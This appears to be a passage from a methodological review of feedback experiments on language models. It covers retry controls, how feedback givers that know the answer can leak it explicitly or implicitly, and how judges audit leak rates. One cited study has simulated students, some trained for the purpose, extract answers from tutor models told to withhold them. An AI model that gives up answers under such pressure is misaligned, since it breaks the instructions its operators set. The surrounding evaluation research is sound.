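A retry control doesn't detect answer leakage. On Codeforces, Llama 1B gained 1.0 point from plain retries and 20.1 points when GPT-OSS-120B gave it feedback. The feedback clearly caused the larger gain, but the control can't show whether Llama 1B learned what was wrong with its program or was given most of a working one.

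### A control that shares the first attempt

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, used shared first attempts to test an agent that keeps notes. The agent worked on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which require operating a computer through typed commands. It had up to four attempts per task, and after each one a hidden checker returned a single bit, success or failure. After a failure, a second agent read the task, the record of the failed attempt and that bit, then revised the notes for the next attempt. The second agent never saw the tests or the expected output.

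In the control, the agent retried with its original notes frozen. Both conditions continued from the same first run, so they differed only in what the second agent had written.

The agent solved 30 tasks in one attempt without notes. With up to four attempts, it solved 51 with frozen notes (the control) and 53 with revised notes. With revised notes, it solved 7 tasks that it failed in the control and failed 5 that it solved there. This difference of 2.3 points could easily be chance (p = 0.774), and two runs with identical frozen notes differed by 5.7 points. Comparing 53 with 30 would therefore exaggerate how much the agent learned from its failures.

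This doesn't show that the notes were useless, because with only 12 tasks coming out differently, the split would have had to be at least 10 to 2 to reach significance. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured the success rate per attempt, which extra attempts can't raise. On the 56 tasks where the second agent had added to the notes, the rate rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, although the 95% interval (−0.9 to +9.8 points) included zero. They ran one task 16 times per condition, and the agent succeeded 7 times with the original notes and 15 times with the revised ones. The notes probably help on some tasks, but most of the benefit doesn't show up when each task gets four attempts.

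Plain retries also did well in *VRL-Bench* (2026), where an agent with no memory of its earlier attempts went from 36% to 50%. The same study found a benefit from reflection in a simulated household, where an agent that saw its stored reflections on about three-quarters of its retries had a mean cumulative success rate 7.1 points higher than one that never saw them.

### Revising with and without a user's complaint

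Most of these experiments use automated checkers, but ordinary users give feedback in conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions of the same answer made with and without a user's comment. They took answers to 500 difficult questions from real users and had a model write four flawed versions of each, with a different type of error in each version, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing step. A model then revised each of the 2,000 flawed answers once with a simulated complaint and once without, and another model judged whether the error was gone.

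Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, a difference of 9.3 points. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it, a difference of 31.6 points. Every answer started out wrong, so without the no-feedback control, Qwen's entire 80.8% would have been attributed to feedback.

The advantage also appeared in 1,000 real conversations, where feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because the judge's decisions agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

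The scoring method can matter as much as the control. When a judge model compared Gemini's two revisions of the planted errors, it chose the one without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. An evaluator who relied on these choices would have concluded that feedback made the answers worse.

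### The verdict inside the control

A common objection to retry controls is that they still give feedback, because even a bare request to try again implies that the previous answer was wrong. In the running example, the solver recovered 70 items in the control, and this hint may account for some of them. Subtracting all 70 would then understate the effect of feedback.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that comments help the solver find its mistakes, both runs should include the verdict so that its effect cancels out. The 10 points are then what the comments add to the verdict. To measure the total value of feedback, the evaluator needs another run without the verdict.

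Removing the verdict's influence completely takes two changes, because the verdict both prompts the solver to change its answer and determines when the program stops. Independent resampling removes only the first effect. The solver no longer sees the verdict, but the program still checks every attempt and keeps the first correct one. Removing the second effect as well requires making the solver revise every answer, right or wrong, and scoring the last one.

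Suppose that in such a run the solver fixes 30 wrong answers, spoils 40 correct ones, and ends at 58%. The total effect of feedback is then 84 − 58 = 26 points, 16 from the verdict and 10 from the comments. The contribution of the comments hasn't changed, but feedback as a whole now appears to help the solver much more.

The first effect, that of telling the solver it was wrong, varies in size across the experiments that isolate it. İşcan extended the prompt for a fresh start with the sentence "Your solution failed the tests" and a request for a different solution, which changed the number of solved pairings by only 3 out of 290 (p = 0.36). *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, found small and inconsistent gains from telling a model that its answer was incorrect. It attributed some of these gains to the model ruling out options on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

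Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a larger effect, using a control prompt that asks for a better response without saying that anything is wrong. They also tested weaker complaints, each on 400 flawed answers. Compared with the control, a bare "wrong" raised Qwen3-8B's rate of fixed errors by 10.3 points, and a complaint that identified the problem but not the solution raised it by 16.7. The full complaint, which also told the model how to fix the error, raised it by 31.6. So roughly a third of the full complaint's gain came from saying the answer was wrong, a fifth from identifying the problem, and almost half from giving the correction.

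## Hints written by someone who knows the answer

A feedback giver that has seen the reference answer can do the solver's work without having to solve the problem itself. This is when it matters most how much work a correction leaves for the solver.

### Explicit and implicit leaks

A feedback message is an explicit leak if it presents something as the answer and the solver would be marked correct for copying it. If the reference answer is 24, a message that gives "20 + 4" as the answer is also a leak if the marking program treats the two as equal. A message about a multiple-choice question can mention all four options without being an explicit leak, as long as it doesn't present the correct one as the answer.

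*EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, uses a wider definition of leakage that also includes any "key intermediate result" the student should have derived. This rule is sensible for tutoring, but it would count nearly every correction of a calculation as leakage, including many that leave most of the problem unsolved.

Implicit leaks are harder to define. They can't be defined as hints that, together with the problem, imply the answer. A well-posed mathematics problem already implies its answer, so every hint would count as a leak, even "check your signs". Logical implication ignores how much work it takes to derive the answer, which is what the benchmark measures.

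A better test is whether a reader who can't solve the problem could get the answer from the hint. Like the solver, this reader sees the problem, the failed attempt and the hint. They can follow instructions and do routine operations but lack the skill the benchmark measures. If they can now give the answer, the hint is an implicit leak.

The result depends on the choice of reader, so an evaluator has to state what the reader can do. The test also has to allow for teaching, because a good explanation may give the reader the missing skill. The evaluator can check whether the reader learned the skill or only followed directions to the answer by giving them a second problem of the same kind, which they can solve only if they learned it.

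### Five hints for one problem

Two numbers add up to 10, and their squares add up to 68. What do their cubes add up to? The numbers are 2 and 8, so the answer is 520. Suppose a solver writes:

1. x + y = 10 and x² + y² = 68.
2. (x + y)² = 100.
3. (x + y)² = x² + xy + y², so xy = 100 − 68 = 32.
4. x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ − 3xy(x + y) = 1000 − 960 = 40.

The mistake is in step 3, where the middle term should be 2xy. The correct product is 16, and step 4 then gives 1000 − 480 = 520.

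Take a reader who can do arithmetic and put numbers into a formula, but who knows no algebra:

| Hint | What the reader still has to do | Implicit leak? |
|---|---|---|
| "Check step 3." | find the mistake, correct it and finish | no |
| "Step 3 expands (x + y)² incorrectly." | find the right expansion and finish | no |
| "(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Use this to redo step 3." | solve 68 + 2xy = 100 for xy, then redo step 4 | no, but only just |
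| "xy is 16, not 32. Redo step 4." | put 16 into the formula in step 4 | yes |
| "The numbers are 2 and 8, and their cubes are 8 and 512. Add the cubes." | add 8 and 512 | yes |

None of these hints contains the number 520, so a search for the answer would pass all five.

The hint that gives the correct expansion is a borderline case. It would leak the answer to a slightly more able reader, one who could solve simple equations. It is also probably the most instructive of the five hints, because its rule works for any problem of this kind.

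The hint that corrects xy to 16 gives away the answer only because step 4 of the solver's attempt already contains the correct formula. If the attempt were hidden, or if step 4 were wrong, the reader would not know how to get the answer from the product. An auditor therefore has to read each hint alongside the attempt it responds to.

A leak in this sense can still be useful feedback. A helpful colleague might well say "xy is 16, not 32". But if the solver then gets 520, the item is poor evidence that the solver can find and fix its own mistake.

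*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) uses a similar graded scale, from a broad hint about process to a "near-solution scaffold" to a full solution. About half of the help that models gave was near-solution scaffolding, which a filter that looks for the answer may miss.

### Early evidence from masked answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that hiding an answer can still leave information about it. They had BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, complete statements of fact, such as one about where Steve Jobs was born.

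BERT answered 30.36% of questions correctly on its own and 41.44% when also given a retrieved paragraph related to the question. Accuracy rose by 29.3 points in the 45% of cases where the paragraph contained the answer and fell by 2.1 points in the rest.

Cao and colleagues then masked the answer wherever it appeared in a paragraph. Accuracy was still 35.66%, so about half of the gain remained. To find out why, they had BERT guess the masked word from the rest of the paragraph, and it succeeded in 60% of cases. In those cases, the masked paragraph raised accuracy on the original question by 21.2 points, compared with 7.0 points in the others. They call this implicit answer leakage.

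The split is imperfect because the same model reconstructed the masked words and answered the questions. It may have already partly learned some of the answers, and its accuracy without any paragraph was higher in the cases it could reconstruct (39.6% against 28.8%). Birthplaces also differ from mathematics problems, because a clue that identifies a birthplace leaves almost nothing to work out, while a clue to a mathematics problem may leave a lot. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a filter that removes only the answer's exact wording.

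### A failed test that prints the expected output

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes the sum of two numbers and the sum of their squares, and returns the sum of their cubes. A test fails and prints "input 10 and 68, expected 520, got 40". The message includes the correct output for that input, but the solver has to submit a program, and a reader who can't program still can't write one that works for every input.

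After a message reveals that a test expects 520 for the inputs 10 and 68, a model might add a single line that returns 520 for those inputs. If that test counts toward the score, the message has leaked part of what the grader checks. If the score depends only on other inputs, the special case doesn't raise it, and the message is ordinary debugging information. An evaluator can avoid the problem by grading on tests whose expected outputs never appear in feedback.

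Cupiał and colleagues ran up to 16 tests on each Codeforces program and showed the feedback giver details of the first failure when available. If the details included expected outputs, nine rounds of feedback could expose nine of the 16 tests. The solver receives these details only through the giver, so it may learn less, and it may use what it learns for legitimate debugging.

The colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI1 don't allow the same separation, because the hidden grid is the whole answer. The giver received diagnostics of mismatches between the solver's grid and the hidden one. Diagnostics that identify the wrong cells can leak the answer even without the correct values. In a two-color grid, for example, a wrong cell must be the other color.

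### What the usual defenses miss

The most thorough defense is to withhold the answer from the feedback giver, as Cupiał and colleagues did in their main runs. The giver may still solve the problem itself and pass on its answer.

Their own sample conversation is a good example. The solver, Gemma 4 31B, had noticed that an ARC puzzle's output was four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but it had transformed some of the copies wrongly. GPT-OSS-120B, which gave feedback only in the runs without reference access, listed the correct transformation for every arm: left unchanged, top rotated 90° clockwise, right 180° and bottom 270°. The solver's next attempt was correct. ARC measures whether a solver can infer a rule from examples, and this feedback contained the whole rule. A reader who could rotate shapes but not infer the rule could have followed it, so it fails the reader test even though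 the giver never saw the answer.

Another approach uses the answer in training but withholds it in the test. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for questions about images. For the training data, GPT-5 wrote hints while seeing the correct answer. An editing step removed direct leaks, and they kept only the hints after which the target model answered correctly. This filter may favor any leaks the editing step missed, since a hint that gives away the answer is especially likely to pass.

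In the test, however, the hint writer saw only the image and the question, so it couldn't pass on the reference answer. Its hints still raised the accuracy of three models by 3.8 to 7.7 points on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Supplying a small model's own answer instead of a hint gave much smaller gains, which suggests that the hints did more than pass on a guess. The reader test is also easy to run on image questions, because a tester can hide the image and check whether another model can pick the right option from the hint.

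Some evaluators show the hint giver the final answer but not the worked solution. The giver then has fewer intermediate results to repeat, but it can still leak the answer explicitly. A capable giver may also reconstruct the steps by working backward from the answer.

Hint givers that see the answer are usually told not to reveal it, but they don't always comply. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) found the answer word for word in up to about 8% of one small model's hints. Even a giver that follows the instruction can write a hint that leaves the solver only the final addition.

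More specific instructions can help keep the answer out of hints. *More Yap Less Meaning* prohibited option letters and the correct value in hints for multiple-choice questions. For questions about whether a sentence about sports was plausible, it also prohibited the words "plausible" and "implausible". But when a question has only two options, telling the model whether it was right or wrong still reveals the answer.

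Many givers reason before they write their feedback, and this reasoning is likely to contain the answer. Cupiał and colleagues therefore had the giver put its message in a tagged block, and passed only that block to the solver. But if the program can't find the block, it passes on the raw text, which may include all the reasoning. This probably happens most with small models, because they tend to make more formatting errors. Cupiał and colleagues also describe small models as prone to leaking solutions. Asking the giver again, or sending only a verdict, would be safer.

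Masking hides the answer after the message has been written. Jiang and colleagues' filter masks the letter of the correct option in its various written forms, all listed names for the answer to a trivia question, and standalone numbers that match the answer to a mathematics problem. It can miss paraphrases and the text of the correct option and, by design, it leaves most intermediate steps in place.

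Masking the answer in a hint can itself leak the answer. If the answer is 2, the sentence "divide both sides of 2x = 14 by 2" becomes "divide both sides of 2x = 14 by [masked]". A reader can infer that the masked number is 2, and therefore that 2 is the answer. Jiang and colleagues checked that their solvers didn't try to predict the masked text, so this probably had little effect on their results.

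The last defense is to delete the revealing passage instead of masking it. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a system edit a solver's work and removed passages that exposed the solution from those edits. They define leakage as explicitly revealing the answer, so their filter doesn't target implicit leaks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deliberately uses parts of correct solutions as hints. A model rewrote whole solutions to stop before the final step, and a pattern search checked that the answer was gone. This stops the solver from copying the answer, but a complete hint of this kind still leaves only the final step to do, like the one that ends "Add the cubes".

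### Interviewers and simulated users with the solution

Leaks are particularly hard to avoid in programming, where the most useful comment is often a piece of the solution. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a one-sentence summary of each programming problem that left out important details. A simulated user, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw the full problem and a correct solution, and was told not to leak the exact solution. Each model worked on the problem for up to five rounds with the user's comments.

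On the APPS benchmark, the average share of tests passed was:

- 33.5% with the full problem, one attempt and no feedback;
- 3.4% with the summary and the solver's own critiques;
- 42.8% with the summary and comments from the user that identified wrong lines and suggested replacement code.

The comments restored missing details of the problem, which could explain a recovery to about 33.5% but can't easily explain the other 9.3 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that the user also gave general guidance on solving problems. Leaked pieces of the solution could also have helped, as could the extra attempts, since solvers with the full problem had only one. Testing solvers with the full problem and the same number of attempts would have helped to separate these explanations. Any leaked information wasn't enough to solve every problem. On LiveCodeBench, a newer set of problems, solvers with code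 comments passed 63.1% of tests, compared with 69.9% for solvers with the full problem.

In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues gave an "interviewer" model the reference solutions to machine-learning projects and had it write hints for the model solving them. For a project that required a particular collection of Amazon reviews, the hint named the function to call and the exact dataset and configuration, "as shown in the reference solution", so the solver only had to copy them.

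Solvers improved most on requirements about datasets and software environments. A model can't deduce the exact name of a dataset, so these gains mainly show that it lacked a fact a colleague would have told it. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific hints may reveal solutions. Their expert annotators rated the quality of 100 sampled hints at 4.32 out of 5 on average, but this is little evidence against leaks, because a hint that contains the solution can be very useful.

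The simulated user in *SWE-DIVE* (2026) also gets the reference solution, and it reads each change a coding agent makes. It comments on how the agent implements the task, not on what the agent should build. This seems riskier than clarifying the task, because comments about implementation are closer to the solution.

### Feedback Friction

Jiang and colleagues set out to give solvers nearly ideal feedback and see whether they could make full use of it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and two kinds of long multiplication. Each solver had up to ten rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The experiment compared three kinds of feedback:

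- a bare verdict;
- a critique by the solver model itself, written with the reference material in view;
- a critique by GPT-4.1 mini with the same information.

GPT-4.1 mini's feedback worked best. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with verdicts alone. The gains were 33.3 and 13.1 points for Scout, and 26.7 and 6.6 for Llama 3.3. The AIME results come from only 30 problems, so Maverick's gain there is eight problems. Still, the verdict-only runs control for the effect of retrying, so the difference should come mostly from the content of the feedback.

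Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then the scores leveled off. Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with a target accuracy, their estimate of what a solver would score if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the target on the AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. They call this shortfall feedback friction.

On GPQA, the solvers failed to use much of the information in the feedback. Each question has four options, so a solver given only right-or-wrong verdicts would reach 100% by its fourth attempt if it crossed off each rejected option. Given up to ten rounds, Maverick reached 85.9% with verdicts alone and 96.5% with detailed critiques. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options after learning that they were wrong.

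To keep the solvers from repeating themselves, they then sampled 25 answers in each round with more randomness than usual, discarded any that the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but still fell short of the target, so repetition was only part of the problem.

The most surprising result, from multiplication, is that a message can leak an answer without the solver being able to use it. For ordinary five-digit multiplication, the filter hid the partial products as well as the answer, because otherwise the solver would only have to add them up. Both Claude models became nearly perfect. For multiplication in base 16, the filter hid only the final summation and left the partial products visible. By the reader test, these messages leaked the answer to anyone who could add in base 16, yet no solver exceeded 20%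 after ten rounds. The giver also made mistakes in base 16, but the solvers fell short even of a target that Jiang and colleagues had adjusted for those mistakes.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the remaining failures of the two Claude models. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task and the model, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver failed to incorporate the feedback accurately. It attributed most of the others to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

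"Resistance" is a somewhat misleading name because the category doesn't distinguish between a solver that ignored a correction and one that tried to apply it and couldn't. It also includes cases where the feedback offered little to apply. In one example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat, which the benchmark counts as wrong. The feedback was to review the historical timeline and find the earliest crop, without naming one, and Scout chose wheat again. Advice like this can't supply a missing fact, so on a question of pure recall, a hint that doesn't leak the answer may help hardly more than being told the answer was wrong.

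It is unclear how much of the improvement came from leaks. The feedback giver had worked solutions for the AIME and GPQA, and the mask didn't hide intermediate steps, so the feedback may have left Maverick only the last step to do on some of the eight additional AIME problems it solved. The solvers' failures don't rule this out, because a solver that misses a leak on one problem can still use one on another. But the plateau shows that the solvers weren't copying every answer from the feedback.

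Leaks aren't a serious threat to the paper's main claim. If the messages gave away more than Jiang and colleagues intended and the solvers still fell short, the solvers are even worse at using feedback than they appear. Leaks are a problem for anyone citing the 73.3% as evidence that feedback improves Maverick's reasoning, because that claim depends on how much of the reasoning the messages left for Maverick to do.

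### Corrections inside the solver's own text

Choi and colleagues changed how the solver receives corrections by using in-place feedback, where the user edits the mistake directly in the solver's last answer and deletes whatever depended on it. The solver then continues writing from there. In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini simulated the user. It received the reference answer and wrote a critique that identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix. A separate call to the same model then edited the solver's text.

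On GPQA questions without answer options, Qwen2.5-7B started at 10.3%. After nine rounds, it reached 46.0% when the critiques were sent as ordinary messages and 69.1% when they were applied as in-place edits to its text. Leaks in the critiques would raise both scores, so the comparison between the methods is more trustworthy than either score. Leaks could still favor in-place edits, because the solver is probably more likely to use a leaked value once it is part of its own text.

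Choi and colleagues also tried critiques that pointed out the error but not the fix. With ordinary messages, Qwen now reached only 15.9% on GPQA and recovered 7 of the 126 questions instead of 45. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, Gemma 3 4B rose from 49.2% to 67.0% without suggested fixes and to 82.8% with them. So almost all of Qwen's gain on GPQA depended on the fixes, compared with about half of Gemma's gain on MATH. The fixes could have helped because the solver understood and applied the explanations, or because it copied the results. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but it does show that an auditor should examine the suggested fixes.

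One experiment used logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid, for example with the name and favorite drink of the person in each house. After each attempt, a program corrected up to four cells with messages such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice", which explicitly leak parts of the answer. The largest grids have 36 cells, so nine rounds could reveal all of them.

Because a program can check every cell, Choi and colleagues could measure how often solvers fixed wrong cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned. With ordinary messages, this rate fell over the conversation, eventually to below 10%, so by then solvers were working out few corrections beyond the ones they received. The same measurement could be useful for other tasks whose answers have several parts.

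### Does showing the giver the answer improve its teaching?

Cupiał and colleagues tested the effect of reference access directly. They paired four Gemma 4 models as solvers and givers, allowed ten attempts, and varied what the giver saw. The table shows mean acc@k over the ten attempts, in percent:

| Task set | What the giver saw in addition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini | final answer | 15.1 | 33.1 |
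| Omni-MATH | final answer | 42.8 | 47.5 |
| Omni-MATH | full solution | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| ARC-AGI1 | final answer | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Codeforces | reference program | 54.7 | 55.6 |

The effect was large only on Linguini, where acc@10 rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On ARC-AGI1, it rose from 36.2% to 40.8%. On Omni-MATH, the full solution helped the giver no more than the final answer did.

Better teaching could explain this pattern. In Linguini, solvers work out the rules of a language from a few examples, and the thirteen models in the main experiment averaged only 3.7% on their first attempts. A giver that can't solve the puzzle has to guess what is wrong with an attempt, but with the answer it can see which words are wrong and look for the rule the solver missed. Cupiał and colleagues favor this kind of explanation and say access helps when it "resolves a real teacher uncertainty". On Omni-MATH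 the givers could solve more of the problems themselves, and on Codeforces they already had test results.

Implicit leakage could also explain it. A hint giver can reveal a phrase in an unfamiliar language piece by piece, for example by saying first that the verb comes last, then that the noun needs a different ending. Each remark seems to teach grammar, but together they may reveal the answer. A single number is harder to reveal this way without stating it, which could be why access to the answer mattered less in mathematics.

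The Omni-MATH results are evidence against the crudest kind of leakage, because scores there should have risen much more if givers had routinely passed on the answers they saw. An audit by Cupiał and colleagues also flagged no more than 5% of messages on Linguini and Omni-MATH, but a judge that sees one message at a time might not recognize a leak spread across a series of small grammar hints.

Further experiments could separate the two explanations on Linguini. One is to give another model the question and the feedback but not the example sentences. That model would have little basis for working out the grammar, so a correct answer would probably have come from the feedback.

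Another check is to show the giver a wrong answer of a plausible form, much as Luo and Peng planted wrong answers in their sources. If the solver then gives exactly that answer, the giver has steered it toward a target. Good teaching should make this less likely, because the example sentences contradict that answer.

The evaluator could also ask the solver to translate a new sentence in the same language without feedback. A solver that has learned a rule should do better on it. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, earlier help and revised reasoning in the prompt didn't reliably improve performance on new problems, so a higher score on the original item is weak evidence of learning.

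Cupiał and colleagues treat the runs with reference access as upper bounds, partly because answers may leak into the feedback. The 46.3% on Linguini is therefore best read as the highest score reached there using feedback written with access to the answer, not as a measure of how well the solvers learned the languages.

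## Finding leaks in feedback messages

No instruction, filter or mask stops every leak, so an evaluator also has to check the messages that reached the solver. There are usually too many for people to read. Cupiał and colleagues, for example, tested 169 pairings of a solver and a feedback giver, each on 512 Omni-MATH problems. About 76% of first attempts failed, so the first round of feedback alone produced roughly 66,000 messages.

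Evaluators therefore automate most of the work. A full audit has four steps:

1. A program searches each message for the reference answer or an equivalent of it.
2. A language model, the judge, compares messages with the reference answer and flags the ones that leak.
3. People label a sample of messages, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's.
4. The evaluator recomputes the scores, counting successes that followed a leak as failures.

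Most of the audits below stop after the second or third step.

### Searching for the answer

Searching messages for the answer's text works well when the answer is unusual, but short answers produce many false matches. Few messages contain "520" by accident, but if the answer is 2, the search also flags "step 2" and "divide by 2". For this reason, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues avoided exact matching in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), where they audited hints that a small model had written for a larger one.

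One remedy is to count a match as a leak only when a telltale phrase appears next to the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which tests how useful one model's partial reasoning is to another, searched mathematics traces for patterns such as "the answer should be 104". Of its matches, 46.8% were boxed answers, the standard format for a final answer. A tutor's hint is less likely to box the answer, so rules written for solutions may miss more leaks in feedback.

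An exact search for the answer also misses equivalent expressions. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) includes a conversation about a man who catches fish in three rounds. The tutor tells the student to work out "8 + 20 + 32" and only later writes that the total is 60. A search for "60" finds the later message but not the earlier one. An evaluator can catch both by extracting every number and expression from each message and running the benchmark's answer checker on them.

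In that study, the tutors were models that knew the answers to grade-school word problems and had instructions not to reveal them. Simulated students tried to get the answers out of them. A program picked out messages that contained the digits of the answer, and a judge then decided whether each one revealed the answer. The program greatly reduces the number of messages to judge, and the judge removes accidental matches. But this method misses messages that leak the answer without its digits, because the judge never sees them.

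### What the judge counts as a leak

Studies have given their judges very different instructions. Labiad and colleagues told theirs to flag a hint only if it stated the answer's value or something mathematically equivalent. Methods, reformulations and "partial setups" didn't count as leaks.

Cupiał and colleagues had their judge flag a message if the giver "leaked confidential information that trivially helped the student solve the problem". This definition can cover an intermediate result, but the judge must decide what "trivially" means. "Confidential" also fits poorly in runs where the giver had no access to the reference and could leak only what it had worked out itself.

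*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage even more broadly. Its definition includes unauthorized disclosure of the answer or of a decisive calculation, as well as guidance that narrows the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step.

The hints from the sum-of-cubes problem show how much these definitions differ. The answer was 520, and the solver had gone wrong by calculating xy as 32 instead of 16. Read literally, the definitions would probably classify the messages like this:

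| Message | Value only | "Trivially helped" | Key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 520." | leak | leak | leak |
| "Their cubes are 8 and 512. Add the cubes." | no leak | leak | leak |
| "xy is 16, not 32. Redo step 4." | no leak | unclear | leak |
| "(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Use this to redo step 3." | no leak | no leak | unclear |

The leak rate for these four messages could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, so a published rate means little without the judge's instructions.

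The judge's other inputs also affect which leaks it can detect. Labiad and colleagues showed theirs only the reference answer and the hint. Klissarov and colleagues added the question and replaced the reference answer with the full solution. Cupiał and colleagues showed theirs the solution, the solver's attempt and the message. Only this last judge saw the attempt, so only it could have detected that "xy is 16" completes an attempt whose remaining steps are correct.

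Labiad and colleagues print a hint that answers part of a problem but doesn't count as a leak under a value-only definition. The problem asks for a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients count the ways to distribute balls among five jugglers who can each hold at most seven. It then asks for the number of ways to distribute 25 balls. The hint gives the generating function in full, which answers the first part of the question, but the recorded answer is only the final number, 926.

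In another borderline case, GPT-5 was acting as a tutor and told a student that the answer was in a narrow range of whole numbers, such as 9 to 11. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the study, call this implicit leakage but didn't count it, because the tutor had followed its instructions and hadn't stated the answer. If the solver gets several attempts, such a range is nearly as good as the answer, because the solver can try every number in it.

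Some tasks have no single answer to search for. In *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models write research plans and a judge grades them against a list of criteria. To check for leaks, another model labeled whether each criterion could be inferred from the question alone. The share that could be inferred was 3.7% in PaperGym's own training data and 11.9% to 34.1% in five other datasets. An audit of feedback could run this check with and without the feedback message and count the criteria that can be inferred only with the message.

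### Published leak rates

The main published rates use different definitions and different units:

| Audit | What counts as a leak | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues | revealing the solution | 0.3% of cases |
| Labiad and colleagues | stating the answer's value | 0.44% of hints, 3% of problems |
| Cupiał and colleagues | confidential information that trivially helped | at most 5% of messages |
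| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 as tutor | stating the answer | 4.58%, probably of conversations |

Klissarov and colleagues used a string search and a judge to check for leaks in feedback from Gemini and GPT models that had access to the reference solution. They argue that a leak rate of 0.3% is far too low to explain the performance gaps between the models they tested. This argument is persuasive for explicit leaks but weaker for implicit ones, which a string search can't find and a judge looking for a revealed solution may not flag.

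Cupiał and colleagues audited all thirteen feedback givers on Omni-MATH and Linguini, with Gemma 4 26B as the solver. Givers leaked less often when they could not see the reference, and access made the most difference for small models. They don't report checking the judge against human labels. The audit left out ARC-AGI1, the source of their sample message listing the correct rotation for every arm of the cross.

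The small model that wrote hints in the study by Labiad and colleagues never saw the answers, but its training rewarded it when the larger model went on to solve the problem. It could have learned to solve problems itself and put the answers in its hints. This was a realistic concern because the same small model, when trained to answer directly, solved 16.3% of the test problems on its first try, although the larger model had failed each of them 128 times.

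The audit makes it unlikely that the hint writer did this often. The larger model solved 39.2% of the 1,000 test problems within 128 new tries with the hints, compared with 19.0% without them. Only 3% of the problems had a flagged hint, so even if the model solved all of those only because of a leak, about 17 points of the 20-point gain would remain. If the judge caught most of the stated answers, they can't explain most of the gain. It is still unclear how much of it came from hints that gave part of the solution, like the one with the generating function.

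Leak rates also depend on the solver. In the tutoring study, Qwen2.5-32B gave away the answer in 4% of conversations with a student model that had only been prompted to seek it, and in 70% with one trained to do so. Solvers in a feedback evaluation don't normally try to extract the answer, so these rates are a poor guide to leakage in ordinary tests. But training a solver on feedback conversations could reward it for drawing out more revealing messages, so an evaluator who does this should repeat the audit afterward.

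### Checking the judge

Zhao and colleagues compared their judges with two human annotators on 30 tutor messages and 30 student messages. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for tutor messages and 0.88 for student messages. This is good agreement, but the samples are small. If about half of the tutor messages were leaks, a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to about three disagreements, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.

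They also revised the judges' prompts until agreement was high. If they measured the final agreement on the same examples they used for these revisions, it is probably too high. The appendix's prompt for judging tutors asks whether a *student's* response is correct. This looks like a mix-up, so it isn't certain which instructions produced the 0.81.

In one defense against leaks, a judge model screened the tutor's messages and another model rewrote the ones it flagged. With the trained student, this cut Qwen2.5-32B's leak rate from 70% to 4%. But the same judge also measured the leak rate, so any leak it couldn't recognize would pass the screening and go uncounted. Evaluators who filter feedback with a judge should use a different one to check for remaining leaks.

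Kappa combines two kinds of error that affect the results in opposite ways. Missed leaks make the feedback look better than it was, and false alarms make it look worse. False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 0.3% of clean messages will report a leak rate of 0.3% even if there are no leaks.

False alarms are easy to find by reading the flagged messages, but missed leaks take much more work. Suppose 1% of messages leak and the judge catches 60% of them. About 0.4% of the unflagged messages are then leaks, so a person would have to read about 250 on average to find one. The evaluator can save time by planting messages that leak in known ways, such as by leaving only the last addition to do, and counting how many the judge catches. The result applies only to the kinds of leak planted.

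Small human audits can also miss rare leaks. Hou and colleagues read 100 of the hints that their model had written for questions about images and found no leaks. This is reassuring, but if 3% of all the hints leaked the answer, a random sample of 100 would still contain no leaks about 5% of the time.

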